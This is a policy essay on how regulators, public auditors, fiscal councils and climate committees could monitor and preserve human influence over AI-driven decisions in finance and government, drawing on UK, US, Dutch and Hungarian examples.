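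A monitor of human influence should probably start with "comply or explain" recommendations. A binding order needs a precise rule, such as a minimum level of capital, and nobody knows what share of loan decisions people ought to make. A recommendation can be less exact. For example, the monitor could advise a regulator to find out why staff at five large lenders had almost stopped overriding AI decisions, and the regulator would have to investigate or explain why it saw no need.

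### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, began an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025, focusing on whether regulators were doing enough. It received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on January 20, the committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough and accused the financial authorities of a "wait and see" approach.

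The Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run stress tests specifically for AI, and that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. If the Treasury was slow, the Committee wanted the Bank's FPC to use its power to make a recommendation to the Treasury.

In a conventional stress test, banks estimate how much money they would lose in a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and the Bank of England checks whether they would have enough capital left. An AI stress test might instead use scenarios in which trading agents at several firms sell the same bonds within minutes, or a model used by many lenders begins to misjudge loan applicants.

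Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, replied for the Bank on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the "wait and see" description and listed the Bank's work on AI, including its survey, meetings with firms and principles for managing models. She agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI. The Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, adding AI to its tests of cyber and operational resilience, and working on simulations with authorities abroad.

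The simulations have since become Project Logos, run with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Researchers let AI agents manage portfolios in artificial markets to see how they behave. The simulations can show when agents start to copy one another, but not whether a particular bank's staff would notice in time or know how to stop them.

The Bank of England has a reasonable case for moving carefully. A recession scenario draws on many past recessions, but regulators have no comparable record of crises caused by AI, so the losses in an AI test would be largely guesswork. The MPs' complaint is stronger on timing. Breeden herself wrote that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly". By November the Bank was warning in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents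 and groups of them. An early exercise would have been useful even with invented numbers, because banks would have had to find out which of their AI systems' decisions no person could take over.

The Treasury named its first critical third parties in July and had nine by November. The Committee wanted this, but its report may not be the cause, since Breeden said in April that preparations were already advancing. The FCA also became more active. In July it published a review of AI in retail finance, and in October it published examples of good and poor practice (*AI in financial services*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) connects the July review to the MPs' criticism.

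The exchange also revealed a conflict of interest, because a regulator that has encouraged banks to adopt AI may be slow to conclude that they have handed over too much control. Breeden told the MPs that the Bank was "proactively promoting the responsible adoption of new technologies", and UK law gives the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness. The two regulators' funding is better protected from ministerial cuts than that of the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, because it comes from fees paid by the firms they regulate.

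### What other sectors could copy

Much of this system depends on licences. A financial regulator has a list of every bank, can require banks to answer its questions as a condition of doing business, and can ultimately close a bank that refuses. Electricity companies, airlines and hospitals also need permission to operate in most countries, so their regulators could collect similar data. But almost no employer needs a licence to use software that rejects job applicants. A monitor would need a new law, or a statistical office's compulsory survey, to collect data from all of them.

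A stress test produces a clear result because a bank's losses and capital are both sums of money, and regulators can set a minimum level of capital. Human influence has no common unit, which makes a similar test harder to design. Even in finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) found it difficult to link indicators of AI use to particular dangers. A benefits office has no equivalent of capital that falls as its caseworkers lose control.

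Regulators could measure whether people could take decisions back from AI systems, which is one part of human influence. UK banks and insurers must already identify their important services, set a limit on how long each could be disrupted and test whether they could stay within it. A bank can pass such a test by switching to a second supplier's software. A test of human influence would rule out such a switch and measure how much of the work staff could do themselves.

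Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day, and software decides 950 of them. The lender has 12 loan officers, who can each assess 15 applications a day without the software. If the software stopped, they could decide 180 applications a day, or 18% of the total. If the lender cut the team to six the following year, that figure would fall to 9%, even if the software still left the same 50 cases to staff. A city's housing office could run the same exercise without a licence or any loss of money, and an auditor could check the result by watching the staff work for a day.

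The trading record would also work well outside finance. An employer or a ministry could note for each decision whether a person or a program was primarily responsible, using software that in most cases already keeps a log. In finance, a supervisor can inspect the log and punish false entries. Without such a supervisor, a manager could list an official as responsible for thousands of decisions the official had never read.

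## Public auditors examining government use of AI

A country's supreme audit institution, its highest public auditor, is the outside body best placed to inspect the decision logs of central government ministries. It checks the government's accounts every year and runs performance audits, which examine whether programmes work and whether officials spend money well. It can read a ministry's own files, whereas statistical offices mostly survey private firms.

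### Independence and access to records

The auditors' international association, INTOSAI, set out basic guarantees in its Lima Declaration of 1977. An auditor should be independent of the bodies it audits, have protection from outside influence, and have access to all records on public finances. INTOSAI's Mexico Declaration of 2007 expanded these guarantees into eight principles:

- a legal framework that protects the auditor's independence in practice
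- secure terms of office for its leaders
- a broad mandate and free choice of what to audit
- unrestricted access to information
- a right and a duty to report
- freedom to decide what to publish and when
- a way to follow up recommendations
- enough money and staff, under the auditor's own control

The declarations do not bind governments, but the list would be a good starting point for a new monitor's charter because it covers independence, mandate, data powers and part of the link to action.

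National laws give top auditors strong protection from dismissal. The head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves a single 15-year term, and the law does not let the president dismiss them. The head of Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) serves ten years, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove them early. Board members of the Netherlands Court of Audit hold office until they are 70. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had no such protection. A vacancy can still weaken an audit office, and in October 2026 GAO had only an acting head (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*).

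GAO's right to see records is also weaker in practice than in law. GAO spent 18 months examining what access the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had to computer systems at six agencies. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, reports that two agencies did not answer GAO's requests for information and four gave incomplete answers. One agency's lawyer argued that GAO could not audit at the request of a committee's senior opposition member. GAO replied that none of the agencies' reasons affected its legal right to the information, but it could not determine how much access DOGE had.

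GAO can sue for records, but a judge dismissed its 2002 case against Vice President Dick Cheney. Pressure from Congress can work better. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* describes how the Education Department under President Biden delayed giving GAO information until members of Congress intervened. An auditor's access to records may therefore depend on whether the majority in parliament wants to know what they contain.

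### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit has tested a few algorithms closely and counted many. It developed basic requirements for algorithms in 2021 because the government had none. According to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, the requirements cover governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general computer controls such as limits on who can log in.

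The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) applied these requirements to nine algorithms, and six failed. Some of the algorithms only supported officials, for example by finding the right address for a traffic fine, while others made decisions partly automatically. The Court also reported that after the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, officials had to do more of the work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Few monitors have recorded what happens when people take work back from software, and the Court could collect this evidence whenever an agency retires a system.

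The 2024 count was much broader but less detailed. The Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they used, were trying out or had abandoned in the past five years, and all of them replied (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024).

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Systems listed | 433 |
| In use at the time | 120 |
| Current systems and experiments with a risk assessment | 132 of 287 (46%) |
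| Systems in the public algorithm register | 22 of 433 (5%) |
| Systems in use whose performance was unknown | 42 of 120 (35%) |

The Court did not check these answers. The organisations also chose each system's risk category under the EU's AI Act. The Court pointed out that they had an incentive to choose a low one, because high-risk systems face strict rules. The organisations classified only 30 current systems as high-risk.

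The count's definition of AI is a bigger problem for monitoring human influence. It covers only systems that learn from data, so it leaves out software that follows rules written by people, such as a program that applies the law to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The 2022 audit included both kinds.

The Court's follow-up has been limited. Its count was a "focus investigation", a quick format that excludes judgements and recommendations, so ministers had nothing specific to carry out. When MPs asked what the government would do, it replied that the AI Act would make risk assessments compulsory for high-risk systems and pointed to existing tools, according to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Dutch policy called for all high-impact AI systems to be in the register by the end of 2025, but the Court does not appear to have repeated its count since. A different body,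 the justice ministry's inspectors, exposed the next prominent failure, reporting in February 2026 on faulty algorithms that the probation service used to assess whether people would reoffend (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

### The American inventories

US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks these inventories, and its counts of use cases have all risen quickly.

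| Scope | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 11 agencies, all AI | 571 in 2023 | 1,110 in 2024 |
| The same agencies, generative AI | 32 in 2023 | 282 in 2024 |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | 10 in August 2022 | 126 in June 2025 |
| All reporting agencies | 1,757 in 2024 | 3,611 in 2025 |

The figures for the 11 agencies come from GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), and the government-wide totals from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Most of the listed uses were still in pilots or earlier stages, and the total excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as FedScoop notes.

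GAO's review of the tax agency, *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), shows how little such a list can reveal. Of the 126 uses listed, 65 did not have to appear in the public inventory because they were sensitive or experimental. GAO found flaws in 62 entries, and over a quarter of all entries did not state how the AI was supposed to help. The list also left out tools that investigators used to build criminal cases. An earlier GAO review had found that the list omitted a contractor's AI for verifying taxpayers' identities. IRS officials had not known that the contractor used AI.

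Part of the growth at the IRS came from better counting, because 43 of the uses had begun before the first inventory but were added only in 2023 or later. The count can also stay the same while agencies use software for more decisions. The IRS built one system to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units later began using it to decide which taxpayers to audit for suspected errors, but the IRS still listed it as a single use. GAO wanted separate entries, and IRS officials disagreed.

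Inventories elsewhere have similar gaps. In 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' AI inventories (*Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*). In May 2026 it criticised the Small Business Administration for reporting its AI uses inconsistently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. GAO's checks revealed that the published totals are much less reliable than they appear.

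### Britain's register of algorithms

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) reports to the Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that questions senior officials about the auditor's findings. In March 2024 the NAO published a survey of government bodies, which found that AI use was not yet widespread but that 70% of the bodies were piloting or planning it (National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*).

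The survey also exposed gaps in the public register, which uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A minister told Parliament that departments must register tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). Only eight of the 32 bodies that answered said they always or usually followed the standard, and the register contained just seven records at the time, according to Computer Weekly.

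By January 2025 the register had 33 records. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) called progress slow and asked the technology department to report back on compliance within six months. Ministers have since given conflicting totals. Clark said in July 2025 that the government had published over 70 records, but in November Murray (2025) said "over 36" in *Public Sector*. The lower number may be out of date, but the inconsistent totals make the register a poor basis for a time series.

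Nobody knows how many records there should be. The campaign group Open Rights Group cites about 1,500 public-sector AI contracts in *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, but many of these probably cover tools that do not need a record. A better check would be for an auditor to list the ten kinds of decision that affect the most people, such as those on benefit claims and visa applications, and find out whether each one that uses software has a record.

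Ordinary financial audits can also reveal that a government is using an AI system. The welfare department disclosed in its annual accounts that it was using machine learning to flag possible benefit fraud and stop payments before they went out. The Public Accounts Committee then asked for a yearly report to Parliament. In *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust Commons committee warns*, Public Law Project called this too weak. Such a report would be more useful if it included how many payments the software stopped and how many of those officials then released.

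### Testing one decision system

An auditor can learn far more about human influence by testing one system than by counting hundreds of them. GAO's 2021 AI Accountability Framework groups good practice under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and the Dutch requirements cover similar topics. An auditor could combine both with ordinary audit methods in five steps.

| Step | What the auditor examines | What this shows about human influence |
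|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The law, the contract, and who set the rules and thresholds | Which choices people made in advance |
| Data | A sample of records, traced back to their sources | Whether officials see anything the software does not |
| Model | Past cases, run through the software again, and changes since launch | Whether the ministry or only the supplier can change it |
| Human review | Officials' permissions, decision logs and a fresh assessment of past cases | Whether officials can overrule the software, and whether they do |
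| Appeal | Refused claims, followed to the final ruling | Whether a claimant can reach a person who decides afresh |

Suppose a ministry's software recommends refusing 2,000 housing benefit claims a month, and an official must confirm each refusal. The auditor first tries to change a refusal in a test copy of the software. Officials can confirm a refusal with one click, but the ministry requires a written reason and a manager's approval to change it.

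The logs then show that officials change 20 of the 2,000 refusals, or 1%, and spend a median of 25 seconds on each claim. To find out whether they are deferring to the software or rightly agreeing with it, the auditor picks 200 of the refusals at random and asks experienced assessors to decide them again without seeing the software's recommendation or the official's decision. The assessors grant 20 of the claims, of which the officials had granted only two. Extrapolated to all 2,000 refusals, this means about 180 people a month lose money they should have received because nobody corrected the software.

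With a sample of 200, the software's true error rate could be from about 7% to 15%, but even 7% is far above the 1% of refusals that officials change. This method also avoids planting false claims in a live benefits system, where they could delay real ones.

Comparing teams would help explain the result. If the ministry assigns claims at random and one team changes 6% of refusals while another changes none, the difference probably comes from the teams and their managers. The auditor could then interview staff about targets and what happens to people who disagree with the software.

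Appeals provide weaker evidence, because many people who lose a benefit never appeal. But the auditor can check whether the appeals officer reads the original documents or only the software's summary. An officer who sees only the summary may repeat the original mistake.

Real audits have not usually focused on human review. GAO assessed a Homeland Security tool that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. It found that the department had fully adopted four of 11 practices from GAO's framework, partly adopted five, and not adopted the two concerning the sources and reliability of the tool's data. In its follow-up notes to *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), GAO records that officials listed the tool's reliance on human review as a limitation. That makes sense if the goal is speed, but a monitor of human influence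 would want to know what the reviewers caught before the department reduced their role.

### What happens to recommendations

Auditors can recommend changes but cannot order them, so they track whether agencies carry out the recommendations. GAO gives each one a public status, such as "open" or "closed – implemented", with a note on the evidence. It verifies agencies' claims that they have made the changes. When Homeland Security submitted its 2023 AI inventory to show that it had fixed earlier problems, GAO found gaps in the inventory and left the recommendation open.

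How often agencies carry out GAO's recommendations varies widely. Historically, they have carried out roughly three-quarters within four years. Homeland Security carried out all eight on the cybersecurity tool within a year. But in May 2025 GAO gave the department a list of 39 priority recommendations on all subjects, and by July 2026 it had carried out only five of them, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The eight may have been easier because they were narrow technical fixes. For seven of them, GAO accepted a new document as evidence, such as a monitoring plan or a description of who was responsible for what. A recommendation to let caseworkers overrule software would need a stricter test, because a ministry could write the policy without anyone using it.

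An auditor can also go to the legislature when an agency has not carried out its recommendations. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Defense Department, which had reported 378 AI uses, to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI (*Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*).

In Britain the government replies formally to the Public Accounts Committee, and departments then write to the committee about their progress. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises the technology department's letter of May 2026 on the AI report. The department said it would still carry out every recommendation but postponed most of the deadlines. For example, it moved its framework for buying AI from January to September 2026, and its work on digital leadership from June to December. The delays are public, although the MPs could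 not prevent them.

### What audits miss

Audits are slow. GAO began its IRS review in April 2024 and published it in March 2026, using an inventory that was by then nine months old. An agency could move a whole category of decisions to software in that time. The Dutch focus investigation was quicker, partly because the Court did not verify the answers it received.

Performance audits are also too few and too varied to show a trend. The nine Dutch algorithms were not a random sample, so their failure rate does not apply to the rest of the government. An auditor could instead choose ten systems that handle large numbers of decisions and repeat the same test of human review every two years. The results would not represent a whole government, but they would show whether officials were losing influence over some of its most important decisions.

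A national auditor's mandate generally covers only the use of public money. The auditor may be able to follow a contract to a ministry's supplier, but it has no reason to inspect a private lender. In many countries, other auditors cover local government, so the national auditor might never examine a city's housing office. Ministries can also acquire AI without noticing because it comes inside ordinary software, as one Dutch organisation told the Court of Audit.

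An auditor's usual concern with value for money could work against human influence. If software decides claims accurately at a tenth of the cost, an auditor may well recommend using more of it. In its 2025 report, the Public Accounts Committee pressed the government to expand successful AI pilots as well as to be more open about them. British law also bars the NAO from questioning the merits of policy. It could report that officials no longer decide claims, but if ministers had chosen this, it could not say they were wrong to do so.

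Few people have the skills for this work. In the NAO's survey, 70% of government bodies said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was holding back their use of AI, and auditors need many of the same people. GAO plans to make it easier to hire AI specialists and to assess how the government uses and oversees AI, but Will reports that many staff have left GAO's IT unit. Testing human review is less demanding than inspecting the model itself. It requires someone who can analyse logs and several people who know benefits law well enough to decide a claim without the software. A ministry that has relied on the software for long enough may no longer employ people with that knowledge of the law.

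## Independent fiscal councils as a model

A fiscal council is a publicly funded, non-partisan body that assesses a government's budgets and forecasts without setting policy. It estimates what a plan will cost before parliament votes on it. Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, contrasts fiscal councils with public auditors, which mostly inspect what a government has already done. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. A similar body that monitors human influence over AI-run systems could examine a plan to automate benefit claims while ministers can still change it.

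### Why governments underestimate costs

Suppose a country has an economy of £1,000 billion, collects 40% of it in tax and limits its deficit to 3% of GDP. The government wants to spend £438 billion next year. If the economy grows by 1.5%, tax will bring in £406 billion and the deficit will be 3.2% of GDP, which breaks the limit. If the finance ministry predicts 2.5% instead, the forecast deficit falls to 2.7% and the budget appears to comply. Few voters would notice the difference between the two growth figures, and the shortfall would become clear only after the money was spent.

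In the slides *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, Casey (2026) gives short-termism as one reason for having fiscal councils. Another is the "common pool" problem, in which each group gains from public spending on itself while all taxpayers share the cost.

Both problems could arise when a government reports on its own use of AI. A ministry that replaces caseworkers with software saves on salaries this year, but it may not discover for several years that none of its remaining staff can decide a difficult claim. Each ministry might also assume that it could borrow experienced staff from another if its software failed. This is reasonable for one ministry but wrong if they all cut staff together. Ministers who have promised savings from AI would have little reason to check whether this expertise was being lost.

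### The OECD's principles and Britain's budget office

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) contains 22 non-binding principles. They are a useful checklist for Britain's council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which the government set up in 2010.

| Feature | What the OECD recommends | What the OBR has |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A mandate set in law, with freedom to start its own studies | A 2011 act that lets it choose how to do its work but bars it from assessing alternatives to government policy |
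| Information | Full and timely access, guaranteed in law | A legal right to government information it reasonably needs |
| Appointments | Selection on merit, with fixed terms and set rules for dismissal | Three leaders on five-year terms, chosen by the chancellor (finance minister); MPs on the Treasury Committee can veto an appointment or dismissal |
| Budget | Enough money for the mandate, ideally promised for several years | Funding for several years at a time, set by the Treasury |
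| Public reporting | Free publication of reports, data and methods on dates set in advance | At least two published forecasts a year, on dates that depend on the chancellor's |

The OBR meets most of the principles, and it has more influence over official forecasts than most councils do. It took over forecasting from the Treasury, so the government normally uses the OBR's figures as its own. Only five of the EU's 31 councils produce the economic forecasts behind their governments' budgets, according to the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025).

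The ban on assessing alternative policies keeps the OBR out of party politics, but a similar ban would seriously limit a monitor of human influence. The monitor could report that a plan would leave few officials able to decide claims, but not that a slower plan would keep more of them.

A council with a legal right to information also depends on officials to volunteer what it does not know to ask for. In October 2024 the OBR reported that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets before its March forecast. About three-quarters of EU councils have a legal right to the information they need, but the Commission found that some still struggle to obtain budget data.

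Many councils are also small. The median EU council has 6.5 staff and a budget of about €900,000, and very few countries protect that budget by law. Malta links its council's funding to inflation, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances. A council this small can check the government's budget because the finance ministry has already collected the numbers, but a monitor of human influence would have to collect much of its own data.

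### Whether councils work

*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) used the IMF's dataset of fiscal councils to study 27 EU countries. The paper compared years in which a country had a council with years in which it did not. Forecast error was the government's forecast minus the outcome, so a positive average meant that the government had been too optimistic. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all countries in the same year.

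| Outcome | Difference associated with having a council | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism in growth forecasts | Slightly less | Could easily be chance |
| Optimism in budget forecasts | About 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of GDP less | Weak |
| Size of budget forecast errors, in either direction | About 1.1 points of GDP smaller | Moderate |
| Compliance with deficit and spending rules | About 1.1 points of GDP better | Moderate |
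| Compliance with debt rules | No improvement | |

The budget figures leave out interest payments on debt. The researchers measured compliance as the distance between a rule's limit and what the government did. They found that governments with over-optimistic budget forecasts complied less well afterwards, so councils may improve compliance partly by making forecasts more realistic.

A more recent paper, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026), supports the finding on forecasts. It uses an original dataset covering 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Because countries introduced councils in different years, the researchers could separate the effect of a new council from trends that affected every country. Growth forecasts became more accurate within two years of a council's creation, but forecasts of revenue and spending took four or five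 years to improve. A government that judged a new AI monitor after its first two reports might therefore abolish it too soon.

Evidence on deficits themselves is harder to interpret. *An evaluation of IFIs impact on EU countries budget deficits*, by Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean, found that EU countries with councils ran smaller deficits between 2000 and 2019, but Romania's fiscal council, which had an interest in the result, published the paper. Fiscal rules also remain easy to break. Alonso and colleagues found that, across all countries with such rules, deficits were above the limit 47% of the time from 2004 to 2024, although some of those countries had legally suspended their rules and fewer than half had a council.

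The main difficulty is separating a council's effect from the fiscal discipline of the country that created it. Kopits points out that a council may be a sign of a government's existing commitment to careful budgeting. Researchers can control for lasting differences between countries, such as a long history of careful budgeting, but this does not account for a newly elected government that creates a council and also, for its own reasons, starts to publish honest forecasts.

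The effect of the councils that the EU required after its debt crisis is hard to isolate, even though governments did not freely choose them, because the EU tightened its budget rules and lenders watched governments more closely in the same years. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare these councils with ones that governments created on their own initiative, but had too few cases to reach a firm result.

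Another problem is that the dataset records a council's legal arrangements but not whether they work in practice, as the IMF acknowledges on its *Fiscal Council Dataset* page. The 2016 version lists Hungary's council as active since 2009 and does not show that the government dismantled it after less than two years.

### Hungary's council loses its staff

Hungary created its Fiscal Council in 2008 as part of a rescue programme with the IMF and the EU, after years of large deficits and unreliable forecasts. On paper it was well protected. Its three members had nine-year terms, longer than two parliamentary terms, and public bodies had to give it data within two weeks. Parliament elected the first members unanimously. In three days, the council's staff estimated the cost of about 300 proposed amendments to the 2010 budget and found that the great majority broke the rule against adding to the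 deficit.

The party Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and presented its first budget that autumn. The council said the budget did not explain how its main figures followed from the government's economic assumptions, according to MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). It also considered the medium-term projections grossly optimistic because they relied on a flat income tax to produce strong growth. The council still expected the deficit to fall, and its criticisms were ordinary for a fiscal council.

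A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting almost all of the council's funding. WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a copy of an online encyclopedia article, reports a proposed cut from 835 million forints to 10 million. By the end of the year parliament had abolished the council's staff and dismissed its members. The central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and an unpaid, part-time chair replaced the members. The government said it wanted to save money.

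Kopits chaired the original council, so he is an interested witness, but the changes in the law are a matter of record. He compares the council with the central bank governor, whom the government also tried to remove. The governor kept his job because EU treaty law protected him and the European Central Bank objected, but no such law protected the council. A parliamentary majority that can create a monitor can normally abolish it, so rules set above the national level may be the only legal protection against a majority as large as Fidesz's.

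Hungary's 2012 constitution later required the new council's consent to each budget, a power that almost no other fiscal council has. But a veto does little to constrain a government that its holders are unlikely to oppose. The president had appointed the chair, and a former Fidesz member of parliament ran the audit office.

### Britain's budget without a forecast

On September 23, 2022, the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had sent him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it, but he did not take up the offer. No law required him to, because he presented the cuts as a "growth plan" rather than a formal budget.

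The pound fell to a record low against the dollar three days later. Interest rates on long-term government bonds rose so quickly that many pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed rates up further. On September 28 the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop the spiral. Kwarteng lost his job on October 14, his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later, and Prime Minister Liz Truss announced her resignation on October 20.

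The missing forecast cannot explain all of this. Investors would probably have disliked such large tax cuts even with a forecast attached, interest rates were already rising around the world, and the pension funds' borrowing made the fall in bond prices much worse. But without a forecast, investors had to guess how much the government would need to borrow, and it looked as if ministers did not want to know.

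A new government responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before ministers announce measures that would cost at least 1% of GDP in any year, the Treasury must ask the OBR for an assessment. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce a report as soon as it can. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. The act prevents ministers from avoiding scrutiny by leaving the OBR out, although a government can still go ahead with a bad plan.

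### An early release and a resignation

The OBR caused its next crisis itself on November 26, 2025, when it accidentally made its forecast available online about 40 minutes before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was due to present her budget. The BBC reported that the OBR had made two errors in setting up its website, and that someone guessed the document's address at 11:35. There was no cyberattack. The OBR's investigation concluded that the leak was the worst failure in the office's 15-year history, and the chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on December 1, the day the findings came out. Scottish Financial Review's *OBR chair Hughes resigns after budget leak scandal* (2025) quotes his letter, in which he stressed that the government, Parliament and the public must have confidence in the OBR's work.

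Hughes left over a security failure, unlike the statisticians in other countries who lost their jobs over accurate figures. Still, the episode shows that a small office can damage its reputation without any mistake in its analysis. The OBR has since tightened its security and, for now, publishes through the government's website as well as its own, according to its *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026). That is probably safer, but a monitor that relied entirely on a government website would give up some control over publication. Security would matter even more to a monitor of human influence that held companies' decision logs, because companies could stop cooperating after one leak.

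### Where the model breaks for AI

Fiscal councils work with accounts whose main definitions governments have already agreed on. Politicians still argue over deficits, as the Greek case showed, but a forecast made this year can be compared with an official figure later. No such accounts exist for human influence. A monitor could begin with a few quantities it can check. Suppose a ministry predicts that, two years after automating benefit claims, its staff will still be able to decide 40% of them without the software. If a test then shows that they can decide only 15%, the ministry overestimated by 25 percentage points. Repeating this for many projects would show whether ministries routinely overestimate how much control they will keep.

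Human influence also has no numerical rules like a 3% deficit limit. Governments could set their own targets for it, as British chancellors do for borrowing, and the monitor could check progress against them. But a government can loosen a target it is about to miss. Alonso and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed at least one between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets. If the monitor had to report such changes, they would at least be public.

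The bond market is the hardest part of the model to replace. A government that ignores its fiscal council may have to pay more to borrow, as Britain found within days. This pressure can fail, as it did in Hungary, which went ahead although investors reacted badly. With AI, investors might reward the behaviour that the monitor warned about, because replacing officials with software can reduce public spending. A fiscal council might also welcome the savings. A monitor of human influence would need another source of pressure, such as a statutory duty to respond or regular hearings in parliament, although a quarter of the EU's fiscal councils received no invitation to appear before parliament in 2024, according to the Commission.

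Fiscal councils also leave decisions to elected politicians. Kopits argues that a democratic government cannot hand budget policy to unelected experts, because it has to balance several goals. The same argument applies to AI in public services, where a government might reasonably accept less human involvement in exchange for faster payments.

The 2024 act's requirement for an assessment before an announcement would be easier to copy than the bond market. A law could require an independent assessment before any ministry let software decide more than, say, 100,000 cases a year. The assessment would estimate how many cases officials would still review and how long they would need to take the work back. Ministries could try to avoid the threshold by automating in small steps, so it would have to apply to the combined changes to the same service over several years. The law would not cover private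 lenders or employers, whose plans never come before parliament in a budget.

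## The UK Climate Change Committee and the duty to respond

Britain's Climate Change Committee advises the government on cutting greenhouse gas emissions and reports to Parliament on progress every year. It is the oldest of more than 40 national climate advisory bodies, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. Unlike a fiscal council, the committee cannot rely on bond investors to penalise a government that ignores it, but ministers are legally required to respond to it publicly.

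### The yearly cycle

The *Climate Change Act 2008* originally required the UK to cut emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to 100%, or "net zero", meaning the UK must remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. Carbon budgets, which limit total emissions over five-year periods, set the path to that target. The minister named in the table is currently the energy secretary.

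| Section of the Act | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minister | Ensure that the UK meets the 2050 target |
| 4 | Minister | Set a carbon budget for each five-year period and keep emissions within it |
| 34 | Committee | Advise on the level of each budget |
| 9 | Minister | Consider the advice, and give reasons for setting a different level |
| 13 and 14 | Minister | Prepare policies that will enable the UK to meet the budgets, and report on them to Parliament |
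| 36 | Committee | Report to Parliament on progress by June 30 each year |
| 37 | Minister | Give Parliament a response to the points in that report by October 15 |

Section 9 is close to "comply or explain", because a minister who departs from the committee's advice on a carbon budget must justify doing so. The yearly duty to respond, in section 37, is looser. The minister must respond to "the points raised" but does not have to accept any of them or offer an alternative.

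The minister can also extend the October deadline by an order, which Parliament can reject. Replies have often come after October 15. The government's reply to the 2022 report, *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023), came in March 2023, more than five months after that date. The 2025 reply was two weeks late.

The committee's independence has weak points too. Ministers appoint its members and fund it. After Lord Deben stepped down as chair in 2023, the committee had only an interim chair for two years. It also has no power to make companies hand over data, though it rarely needs to because the government publishes official emissions figures.

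### One report, from advice to verdict

The committee published its 2025 progress report that June, with 43 recommendations for the UK government and 52 for the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) followed on October 29. Its table lists each recommendation with a written answer but has no column for "accepted" or "rejected", so readers cannot simply count how many the government accepted.

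Earlier replies did include totals, but these were not very informative. In 2023 the government said it was "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the committee's priority recommendations, mostly through existing commitments, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. A year later a new UK Government said it was acting or partially acting on all 35. The Scottish Government uses clearer terms, reporting that it accepted or partially accepted all 18 recommendations in a 2025 report, but "partially accepted" could still cover almost any degree of acceptance.

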